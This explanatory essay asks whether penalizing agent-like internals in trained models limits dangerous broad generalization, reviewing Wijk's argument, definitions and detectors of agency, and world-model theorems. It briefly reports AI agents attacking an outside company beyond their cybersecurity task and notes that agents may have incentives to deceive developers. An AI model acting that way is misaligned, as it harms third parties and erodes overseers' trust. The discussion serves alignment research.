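# Does selecting against agent-like structure prevent overly broad generalization?

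## The argument for selecting against agents, and the objection to it

In machine learning, generalization is how a model performs in situations that were not part of its training. A model is a computer program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on a set of examples. Developers can check only a small part of the situations in which people will later use the model. The usual worry is that it will generalize too little. For example, an image classifier might do well on the test photographs but make mistakes when the light changes. Some AI safety researchers worry instead that a model will generalize too broadly, because one that stays competent far outside the situations its developers tested can also be competent at causing harm there.

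Models that stay competent almost everywhere may tend to work like agents, meaning that they have a model of the world and a goal, and search for actions that serve the goal. If so, developers could select against that structure in training and get narrower models. Hjalmar Wijk set out this argument, and his reason for distrusting it, in an August 2019 comment under his own post, *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*. "Prosaic" alignment means making AI safe when developers build it with roughly today's methods. In the post, Wijk tries to state the problem without the word "agent" (the "tabooing" of the title) to see whether the concept is useful.

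### Training as a draw from a prior

Wijk describes AI development as using large amounts of computing power to make up for a poor understanding of intelligence. This requires a *model space* (all the models that training could produce), a *selection criterion* (a test that the model must pass) and a way to search the space for a model that passes. Real search processes are complicated, so Wijk substitutes a crude one that draws models at random until one passes. The draws come from a *prior*, a probability distribution that sets how likely each model is before any testing.

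The model that comes out is then a sample from the prior conditioned on passing, which statisticians call the posterior. Write P(m) for the prior probability of model m, and P(pass) for the total prior probability of all the models that pass. Then

P(m | pass) = P(m) / P(pass) if m passes the test, and 0 if it fails.

This formula doesn't depend on how m behaves outside the test, so two models that both pass keep the relative odds they started with, no matter how differently they would act later.

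With no test, the posterior equals the prior, and most models drawn from it behave randomly. If the test is strict but covers only a few examples, and the prior barely favours simple models, the typical model that passes has fitted the examples and learned little else. If the test and prior both centre on one task, the resulting model should handle that task and fail harmlessly elsewhere. Wijk placed the machine learning of 2019, when it worked well, in this category. As developers make the test more general and shift the prior toward general solutions, failures should become rarer across a broad domain, but some of the remaining failures may be competent.

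Researchers now study the draw-and-discard procedure under the name Guess & Check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, note that it is equivalent to a single draw from the posterior, so it implements the 2019 picture exactly. Nobody could train a useful model this way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that the chance of randomly drawing starting weights that nearly match Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Practical training instead uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the error.

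Evidence is mixed on whether gradient descent reaches the same solutions as Guess & Check, and the question remains open. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) found that the probability that gradient training arrives at a given function correlates closely with that function's posterior probability under random sampling. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared the two methods on small networks that classify handwritten digits. With 30 training images, the typical random network that fitted them all got 28.5% of new digits right, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the gap narrowed to 75.0% against 88.5%. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical setting, Guess & Check gets worse as networks get wider, until it is no better than chance, and better as they get deeper. Scherlis and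 Belrose think the strict claim that training samples from the posterior is "likely false" for real networks, though they defend looser versions.

The picture seems usable as a first approximation, as long as "prior" also covers whatever the training method favours. The digit results provide little evidence about behaviour far from the training data, since the new digits were of the same kind as the old. Also, when a model fails, Guess & Check discards it and draws a new one, while gradient descent, used in real training, alters the existing model. This difference matters for any penalty on a model's internals.

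### Benign and malign failures

Wijk adopts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between two ways a model can go wrong outside its test. In a *benign failure*, the model does something random or stupid, with little unexpected effect on the world. In a *malign failure*, which need not involve ill will, the model generalizes competently but not in the way its developers wanted. Most familiar robustness problems in machine learning are benign, and engineers can usually fix them by trying again.

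The post's example is a robot for cleaning up garbage dumps. Its developers run simulations until they find a design that clears all the garbage, then release it in the nearest dump. It clears the dump by building self-replicating, garbage-eating nanobots, which go on to consume the earth. Wijk admits the story is contrived, but it matters to the later argument that the robot has no general intelligence and knows only how to make this one set of nanobots from materials in a dump. Such a robot may not search for actions at all, so a filter against agents could let it through. Wijk also mentions a messier possibility, a generally intelligent system full of blind spots and quirks, some of which eventually lead to catastrophe.

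*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the inept kind of failure *capability misgeneralization* and competent pursuit of the wrong goal *goal misgeneralization*. The standard example of goal misgeneralization, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), comes from the video game CoinRun. Agents learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put coins in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this may be worse than ineptitude because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. A case outside the laboratory came in 2026, when AI agents working on a cybersecurity task attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. According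 to the essay *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, the agents often recognized that this was out of scope.

The two kinds of failure are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in real settings a wrong goal often leads to incompetent behaviour too. An agent can also fail because it misunderstands its situation or plans badly, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that such failures can look very much like the result of a wrong objective to an outside observer.

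### What can be too broad

People who call a model's generalization "too broad" may be referring to its abilities, its goals, or its character. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A model's abilities are too broad when it can do far more, in far more settings, than its job requires. A separate problem is that a model may keep pursuing, in a new setting, something that only happened to match the intended goal in the old one. The CoinRun agents had this second problem even though their abilities were narrow, since they could only play one kind of game.

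Training a language model on a narrow topic can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. The AI developer Anthropic has set out one explanation based on character, called the persona selection model. On this account, a language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, and so to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in it. Further training then "selects and refines a relatively stable persona", as *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* puts it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that, on this account, training a model to answer a question in a certain way teaches it to be the sort of entity that would answer that way, with effects well beyond the question.

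The 2019 argument is about limiting a model's abilities outside its domain. A model that does not stay competent there can do little to pursue a wrong goal. The argument includes no way to correct the goal, and it does not address the spread of character traits.

### Hypothesis H

After stating the problem without agents, Wijk reintroduces them through Hypothesis H, a conjecture he calls "hand-wavy". He proposes that if the prior and model space favour simple descriptions strongly enough, and the selection criterion tests performance in a general enough set of situations, then a large share of the posterior will consist of models that internally carry out highly effective expected utility maximization.

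An expected utility maximizer gives every possible outcome o a number U(o), its utility. For each action a open to it, it computes the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes them:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

It then takes the action with the highest value. The word "internally" is important in H because H concerns the computation inside the model, not merely behaviour that an observer could describe in these terms.

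The case for H rests largely on simplicity. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a discussion from the same year, presents it clearly. An agent-like design has something like a slot for a goal, and the same machinery can make progress toward almost any goal placed there, even in a complex environment. Alternatives such as look-up tables, decision trees and long lists of heuristics grow very fast as the environment becomes more complex. This explains why H needs both conditions. Under a narrow test, a short list of tricks may be the simplest thing that passes. As the test widens, the list has to grow while the agent's description stays about the same length, so a prior that favours short descriptions shifts its weight toward the agent.

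Wijk doubts that H is true, because of what alignment researchers call embedded agency and bounded rationality. A real system is part of the world it reasons about, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. It also has limited time and memory, so it cannot compare every action. These limits may make the best available designs differ from the maximizer in the formula. He also states a weaker hypothesis, that developers will be able to find *some* model space, prior and feasible test for which the result holds, and suspects that even this might be false.

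H, as he words it, also doesn't specify how strong a preference for simplicity, or how general a test, is enough, so a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the preference was too weak or the test not general enough. Language models may be one such counterexample. Predicting text from the whole internet is a very general test, and a participant in the *Dilemma* discussion had expected that it might well produce agents, but judged in a later update that it mostly had not. That is one person's impression, and it covers models only as they are after the text-prediction stage.

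### The three steps and the weak one

A commenter asked Wijk how his picture would account for people who hope to make AI safe without building agents. He replied that he was confused about what such an approach would look like, but offered a possible argument in its favour:

1. Models that generalize very competently also seem more likely to fail malignly, so developers might want to avoid them.
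2. If H is true, models that generalize very competently are likely to have agent-like internals.
3. A selection criterion, prior or model space that pushes away from agent-like internals could therefore help push away from models that generalize too broadly.

Step 1 is almost true by definition, because a model that stops being competent in new situations cannot fail competently in them. But the breadth that makes malign failure possible also makes a general system useful, so limiting it sacrifices some usefulness. Step 2 requires a slightly stronger claim than H. Under H, agents make up "a large measure" of the models that pass a general test, but step 2 requires them to be most of the broadly competent ones.

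Wijk objected that carrying out step 3 might make step 2 invalid. H describes what selection produces when it favours simplicity and tests widely. Developers who punish agent-like structure change those conditions, so broad competence may no longer imply an agent. They may end up with models that generalize as broadly, with all the same dangers, but "just look a lot weirder".

Suppose nearly everyone who passes a hard language exam learned from the same textbook, and the authorities ban the book. Anyone who passes after the ban will have learned some other way, but will know what the exam covers just as well, because they had to pass the same exam. If there is no other way to learn, nobody passes. Similarly, when a model has to pass a general test, excluding agents cannot make the selected model less competent on the test, and can at most reduce its competence in situations beyond it.

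How much selecting against agents reduces overly broad generalization depends on why broad models tended to be agents. If broad competence requires a world model, a goal and a search, then a developer who really removes those things also removes the breadth, whatever the prior. But H is only the weaker claim that agents are common among the models that pass because agents are simple. That leaves room for more complicated non-agents that are just as capable but were less likely to turn up, and these would remain to draw from once the agents are gone.

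Wijk had another reason to hesitate about selecting against agents. He would welcome a world where H is true, because researchers would then be much closer to predicting how sophisticated models generalize. They could "just" work out whether they agree with an expected utility maximizer's goal, and then trust it to pursue that goal stably in almost any situation. They couldn't do this with a strange model of some other kind. If the objection is right, a penalty on agents could leave models generalizing broadly while removing what made that generalization predictable.

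Several commenters thought this much too hopeful about agents. One pointed to unsolved problems such as ontology identification, the difficulty of matching the concepts in a system's world model to the things people care about. Another was surprised that anyone would prefer an agent to a non-agent, since an agent may have an incentive to deceive its developers and a non-agent probably doesn't. Replying to the first commenter, Wijk admitted to "drastically oversimplifying", but still thought the task might be much simpler than understanding a strange model whose workings nobody even has the vocabulary to describe.

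The most damaging reply was that even if a model is an agent, someone still has to work out its goals from its internal representations. That could mean understanding what a deep neural network is doing, which does not look much easier than the original problem. The reply also counts against the three-step argument, because developers must be able to recognize agent-like structure inside a network before they can penalize it.

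## What counts as agent-like structure

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning the way a system's internal computation works. If it did, people could infer from a system's agent-like behaviour that it contained certain parts. Wijk's second step, from broad competence to agent-like internals, would then have a firmer basis.

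Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but admitted that the question is not well specified because neither term has a settled definition. He wanted to know whether someone could define them so that the claim is both true and useful, and he mostly expected the answer to be no. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true but empty. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might be a system that has a world model and a goal, and that searches over its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He noted that many of these terms need definitions too. A world model might be anything that carries a lot of information about the environment, and a definition of search might be too narrow to cover everything that should count as search.

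### World model and search as separate parts

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth set out a more demanding version, for which another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered a $5,000 prize. It concerns any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible arrangements. A car factory does this to steel and rubber, since almost no arrangement of those materials is a working car. The conjecture is that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, and that the probability approaches 1 as the system grows or optimizes harder.

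Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan for it. He does not mean listing every action and checking its consequences. The search part must be mostly isolated, exchanging information with the rest of the system only through the problem it receives and the plan it returns. The world model is another such part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search. Wentworth calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question".

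Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. That excludes the standard coherence theorems, which show that a chooser who avoids certain inconsistencies acts like an expected utility maximizer. With his version, the designer of a penalty can look in a network for a specific component that has a narrow interface and turns goals into plans.

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that a capable system need not have such components. Suppose an agent builds a world model and then searches for a plan, and does both by gradient descent. Flint described how to turn it into a different program, which starts with some plan and then repeats three steps:

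1. Draw a number of candidate world models.
2. Score each candidate on the objective that the original agent used for modelling.
3. For each candidate, adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that candidate were true, with bigger adjustments for candidates that scored better.

This program never stores a best world model or a list of the models' probabilities. Flint argued from convergence proofs for gradient descent that the program should still arrive at the original agent's plan, though usually with more computation. Someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell the modelling from the planning. In the longer discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Flint concluded that neatly separating modelling from planning can't be what makes an agent optimal, because every agent that does so has a tangled counterpart that is just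 as good if it has enough time.

The argument is a sketch, and it covers only agents that both model and plan by gradient descent. One reader objected that the new program must still find good world models, whatever it does with them afterwards, which seems right, since the candidates and the scoring rule are still in the code. So Flint's program shows only that an inspector who looks for two separate modules could miss the modelling and planning, not that a system can steer the world without either. Tangled designs may be rare in ordinary training because they need extra computation, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. But a penalty on separate modules would make tangled designs more competitive, and this is the kind of substitution Wijk was worried about.

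### Cases that strain the definition

A giant lookup table that lists an agent's action after every possible sequence of observations would act exactly like the agent without doing any search. Garrabrant did not accept it as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce such a table may be for an agent-like architecture to work out its entries. A program that prints every possible table doesn't refute the conjecture either, since somebody would still have to pick out the right one. He therefore widened the conjecture to say that the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

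The table would be impossibly large, and some proofs rule out lookup tables under stated conditions. Real networks can still partly resemble one, as chess networks do when they play well without explicit search. The widened conjecture is little help to someone applying a penalty, because if the agent is only in the table's history, they will find nothing to penalize in the table itself, even though it generalizes as broadly as the agent that filled it in.

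A commenter asked Garrabrant about the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the well-known story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back and inspects again, as many as forty times. The commenter wondered whether the wasp is not an agent, or is part of a larger agent in which evolution did the searching. Garrabrant wanted a definition general enough to include evolution, though he suspected that agency comes in degrees and that evolution alone doesn't have much more of it than the wasp. The commenter pointed out that the claim is easy to guarantee if "world model" covers anything with information about the world and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes. A penalty on structure defined that broadly would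 apply to every competent model.

The story is unreliable. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The popular version, which philosophers copied from a 1963 book, leaves this out. People had treated one behavioural test on some wasps as evidence about the inner workings of all of them.

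Under Wijk's post, a commenter proposed a primitive bacterium with a thermostat, a light sensor and a salinity detector, each linked to a pattern of movement. An observer could describe it as searching over a three-dimensional map. Wijk had said in that exchange that he was interested in a concrete type of computation that stores world models and goals and actively searches for actions that further the goals. By that standard the bacterium isn't an agent, because only the observer's description contains a map. It is less clear when it would become one if evolution kept adding sensors, memory and connections between them. A penalty on agent-like structure would need either a threshold for what counts as an agent or a measure of how agent-like a system is.

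A model might also contain an optimizer without being one. It could have general optimization machinery that it uses both to make its own plans and to predict what other agents will do. Penalizing this machinery would also penalize a model that uses it only for prediction and has no goal of its own. But exempting such a model is risky, because it could later use the machinery to pursue a goal.

### Definitions by behaviour

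Another approach defines agents by their behaviour and ignores their internals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which people predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, observers can only ask how well treating something as an agent predicts its behaviour, because no fact independent of observers settles whether it is one.

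Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged according to their prior weights, give to the actions someone has observed, and let A be the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

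P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It defined an agent as something that heads for a balloon by a shortest path, allowing for errors, and a device as something that reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles, the calculated odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

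The thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a harder case for a penalty on agent-like structure. It can play well by reacting to the board, without the program's tree search. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore say there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it, although it may not be an agent by Garrabrant's definition.

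In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea. They score a system by how well its decisions fit the hypothesis that it is optimizing a given utility function. Every system perfectly maximizes some function tailored to its behaviour, so to keep the measure from being trivial, they let the function depend only on chosen variables, such as the state of the environment, and not on the system's own actions. They hoped to extend the measure to a network's hidden states, but the version they tested uses only behaviour.

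Developers could compute scores like these during training without knowing anything about the network's internals. But a penalty based on them would test only behaviour, and it would discourage going straight to the right balloon, even though a useful system should do that. It could not distinguish a planner from a reactive network that makes the same moves. The scores also depend on which goals the observer considers. When the triangle in the grid experiment headed for one balloon and then turned to another, the device description fit its path better than the description of an agent with a single fixed goal, but much worse than that of an agent that could switch goals.

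Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that observers can describe a goal at many levels of detail. A mouse running toward cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. All of these goals fit its path through the maze, and they would lead to different behavior only in situations that nobody has tried yet. The paper also describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates a model's capability, then how much of it the model applies to a task. This method separates willingness from skill, but Wijk's argument is about limiting skill.

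### Definitions by causal history

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse goes right to get cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If someone reverses these odds and the mouse learns about it, the mouse will start going left. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

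By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent either. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The finished policy has fixed weights and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

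Developers could apply the test by changing an environment, retraining, and checking whether the policy changes. The result would be little help in designing a penalty, because a penalty has to favour some models over others and every model from the same training process shares the same agent-like history. The test is more useful for a model that adapts without retraining, as a language model can when its instructions describe the change. But competent adaptation to changed circumstances is close to what broad generalization means, so developers who ran this test would be measuring breadth directly and would have little need for the concept of agency.

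### Reading goal-directedness from internals

A penalty on internal computation needs a detector that works on a network's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes on its way to an output). Researchers have built a few, and the main issue is telling whether a detector has found agency or only something that accompanies it.

In an early paper, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) reasoned that policies which do well when rewards are sparse must look far ahead, and so are more goal-directed. To apply this to language models, they trained copies of Llama-2-7B further on maths problems. Some copies received an error signal from every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from only one random token per text. They then trained a classifier to use the models' activations to distinguish the two kinds. The classifier still separated them when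 tested on models trained with a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per text in between. It had evidently detected something consistent about how sparse the training signal was. This validation doesn't establish that the one-token models are more goal-directed than the others, so the connection to agency depends on the analogy with sparse rewards.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a detector can work in general, because very different internals can implement the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realizability. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and had a second classifier guess the task from a network's raw weights. Once they had enough networks for a meaningful result, both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may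 explain the failure. Their experiment also tests something narrower than a structural penalty needs. The small networks only sorted points into two groups, which requires no world model or plan, and the classifier had to distinguish between two goals rather than detect whether a system had a goal at all. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that a detector trained on a sample of agents would recognize all the others.

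*From Prediction to Self* (2026) measures what it calls agency gain. A small network learns to predict a signal in two ways, once from its hidden state alone and once from its hidden state and its own action. Agency gain is how much including the action improves the prediction. With one method of choosing actions, the gain was positive in all five training runs. But a network that always takes the same action scores zero, because the prediction made without the action already accounts for its effect. When trained directly to increase the gain, the network settled on a nearly constant action and the gain vanished. At best, the measure detects one ingredient of agency, a model of the effects of one's own actions, and only while those actions vary.

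The most thorough check so far is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, could reach a marked square on grids written as text. It also trained probes to predict each cell's contents from the model's activations. A small neural network probe got about 70% of cells right. On 11-by-11 grids it got 75.7% right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually placed the model and the marked square within two squares of their true positions, but represented the walls poorly.

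They then compared the model's moves with these maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, and about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded one. This fits a model that acts sensibly on a blurry picture of the grid. But about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, somewhat more than on the decoded map, so the probes had not captured everything the model was using. The experimenters suggest that reducing each blurred position to a single cell lost information.

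Another probe predicted the next ten moves from the activations. It output all ten at once so that it could not build a plan from its earlier predictions. Using activations from after the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. Larger probes were not consistently better, which suggests that the probe was not solving the maze itself. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often continue in the same direction.

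By Garrabrant's definition, these results are evidence of a world model and of something like a plan. They don't show a search, since a network could also produce a plan from learned patterns. They also don't show a goal in his sense. The probes found the target square's location, which is a fact about the grid, and the model's behaviour suggests that other things also influenced its moves. When the experimenters put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key.

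The experimenters also tested whether the model relied on the map that the probes had decoded. They took activations from a run in which the target or the model was in a different position and copied them into the original run. This changed the model's move only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. A penalty that removed the map from those activations might therefore stop the probes from detecting it without making the model any worse at navigating.

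## What broad competence requires inside a system, according to theorems

Wijk's second step assumes that broadly competent models usually have agent-like internals. Several researchers have tried to prove parts of this with what John Wentworth calls selection theorems, which derive something about what a system must contain from how well it performs. So far, the theorems give much stronger support for the claim that broadly competent systems need a world model than for the claim that they need a goal or search.

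### Ruling out lookup tables

Tests alone can't rule out a giant lookup table, because it can copy any behaviour that testers have seen. Alfred Harwood argues in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that testers can rule one out if they also know the program's length. A table must contain every input and output it gets right, so its minimum length grows with the number of tests, while a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs they test.

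Harwood works out this minimum for a table that compresses its entries as well as possible. Suppose testers have tried M inputs, so that the table holds N = 2M entries (M inputs and M outputs), and let nᵢ be the number of times that entry i appears. The best code gives common entries short codewords, with log₂(N/nᵢ) bits for entry i. The table then needs at least

L = Σ nᵢ · log₂(N/nᵢ) bits, summed over the different entries.

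If all the inputs and outputs are different, this comes to N · log₂N. For a program one million bits long, about 31,400 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. A function that often repeats outputs needs more tests because its table compresses better.

Commenters objected that most real programs mix computation with lookup. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a number could compute the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood replied that this program has still captured something about the function, which seems right. But a short program that passes every test might compute a different function that happens to agree on the tested inputs. One commenter thought that which algorithm a program uses matters far more than whether it is a table. This is a serious limitation for a penalty on agents, since ruling out tables leaves every other kind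 of non-agent.

### From tables toward agents

Alex Altair's 2024 post *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* applies the same combination of behaviour and length to agents. Altair imagines running every policy in a large class in every environment in another large class, then discarding policies that fall too far short of ideal performance or whose descriptions are too long. The environments have to vary because a simple trick may be enough for a single type. For example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. The limit on length removes lookup tables, which need a row for every possible sequence of observations and so grow exponentially with time.

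Altair expects the surviving policies to look more like agents as the runs get longer, the required performance rises and the limit on policy length falls. That limit can't fall below the length of an actual agent, because then there might be no surviving policies. The hoped-for theorem would use a model's size, running time and performance to calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have.

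This is close to a mathematical version of Hypothesis H, with its general test and preference for short descriptions. But Altair says it isn't yet a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "amount of agent structure", are undefined. Altair also says a set of policies might approach perfect performance with no agent structure. If so, those policies are the models that would remain after developers penalized agents.

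*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a small theorem in this framework. It treats each policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The input describes the goal, the starting position and everything that has happened so far, and the action depends on the state in which the machine stops. The environment grows in layers, each adding new positions and goals. One policy counts as more robust than another if its total success keeps growing faster as the environment grows.

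A lookup table has a finite number of rows, so it covers only a finite number of goals and starting positions and takes one default action for all the others. In the long run, its success can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. A policy whose success grows faster than that of every such constant policy is therefore not a table, and it must take at least two actions on infinitely many inputs each. A machine with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states, so it must contain loops that lead to both actions. These count as two loops in the post, though both can run around the same ring of states.

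This infers structure from behaviour alone. But even a machine that only checks whether its input has an odd or even number of symbols has such loops, and the post acknowledges that they are a long way from an agent.

### The good regulator theorem

Results about world models go much further. A famous early one is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is a device that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

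They proved something weaker. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, without randomness. The original 1970 paper calls this fixed response a model. But a regulator that does the same thing in every state also responds in a fixed way, and it contains no information about the system. Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, complains that the 1970 paper makes misleading claims and never clearly states what it shows.

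Later versions change the assumptions or the conclusion. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. These beliefs are part of the observer's description, as in Dennett's intentional stance, so developers would have nothing specific inside the system to penalize.

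### Extracting a model with either-or goals

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem of the constant regulator by requiring competence at many different goals. Their world has a finite number of states and actions, and P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can always see the state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

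They prove that someone who can only give this agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Even if an agent achieves goals of depth 101 only half as often as the best possible agent, we can still use it to estimate a true probability of 0.5 to within 0.10.

The method uses either-or goals to find out how often action a in state s leads to s′. A questioner gives the agent a goal that makes it return to s and take action a there a fixed number of times. The agent can succeed either if s′ follows at most r times or if it follows more than r times, but its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. It can't influence the results after that, so its best choice is the more likely outcome. The questioner repeats this for each value of r and notes where the agent's choice changes.

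Suppose P is 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, so for r = 2 a perfect agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so for r = 3 it bets on at most three. The switch between these bets shows that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. But no agent can keep choosing the better bet at every r without information about P, because P determines which bet is better.

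Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem does not guarantee that a competent agent has learned about rare events, because when P is very small, the permitted error can be many times larger than P.

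### Why one-step goals force so little

The bound is useless for goals of depth one, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no proof could give a useful one. To reach a state in a single move, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. If one road leads to the village 60% of the time and another 50%, the right choice is the same as if the figures were 90% and 10%. Choosing well on the either-or goals requires comparing P with a series of thresholds, which one-step goals never require. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is perfect at one-step goals and whose choices fit any value of P from 0 to 1.

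Pursuing a single goal also requires little knowledge, even over a long period. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a world learns about it from seeing the best policy for one fixed reward. With S states and A actions, the observer learns exactly S · log₂A bits. In a world with 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the world needs 1,900 separate probabilities. Writing down the policy as a list of one action per state takes the same 46 bits, so an agent with a single goal needs to store no more than that list.

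So a world model becomes necessary when a system has to handle many multi-step goals. In the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood noted that if selecting for some behaviour tends to produce agents, developers can avoid selecting for it. They could therefore also keep a system narrow by training it only on short or fixed tasks, without changing its internals, but the system would then be less useful.

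### Good performance on average

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does reasonably well on every goal, including the hardest. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a demanding assumption. If an agent isn't optimal, always acts the same way in the same state and ignores earlier events, then for any failure rate below 100%, some sufficiently deep goal will make it fail more often than that. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, and their guarantee that the agent's model is accurate covers only the transitions on which the agent passes. Their algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it checks an agent's knowledge of a world that is already known.

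Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, and allows the agent to choose at random. Take one either-or bet whose better side wins with probability ½ + m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its chance of winning falls from ½ + m to ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as the share of the best possible chance that the agent loses, which here is

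regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

An agent with low regret must therefore rarely pick the worse side, except on bets that are close to a coin flip, where a mistake costs almost nothing. Averaging over all the bets gives

mean error ≤ t/√n + δ/c + O(1/n),

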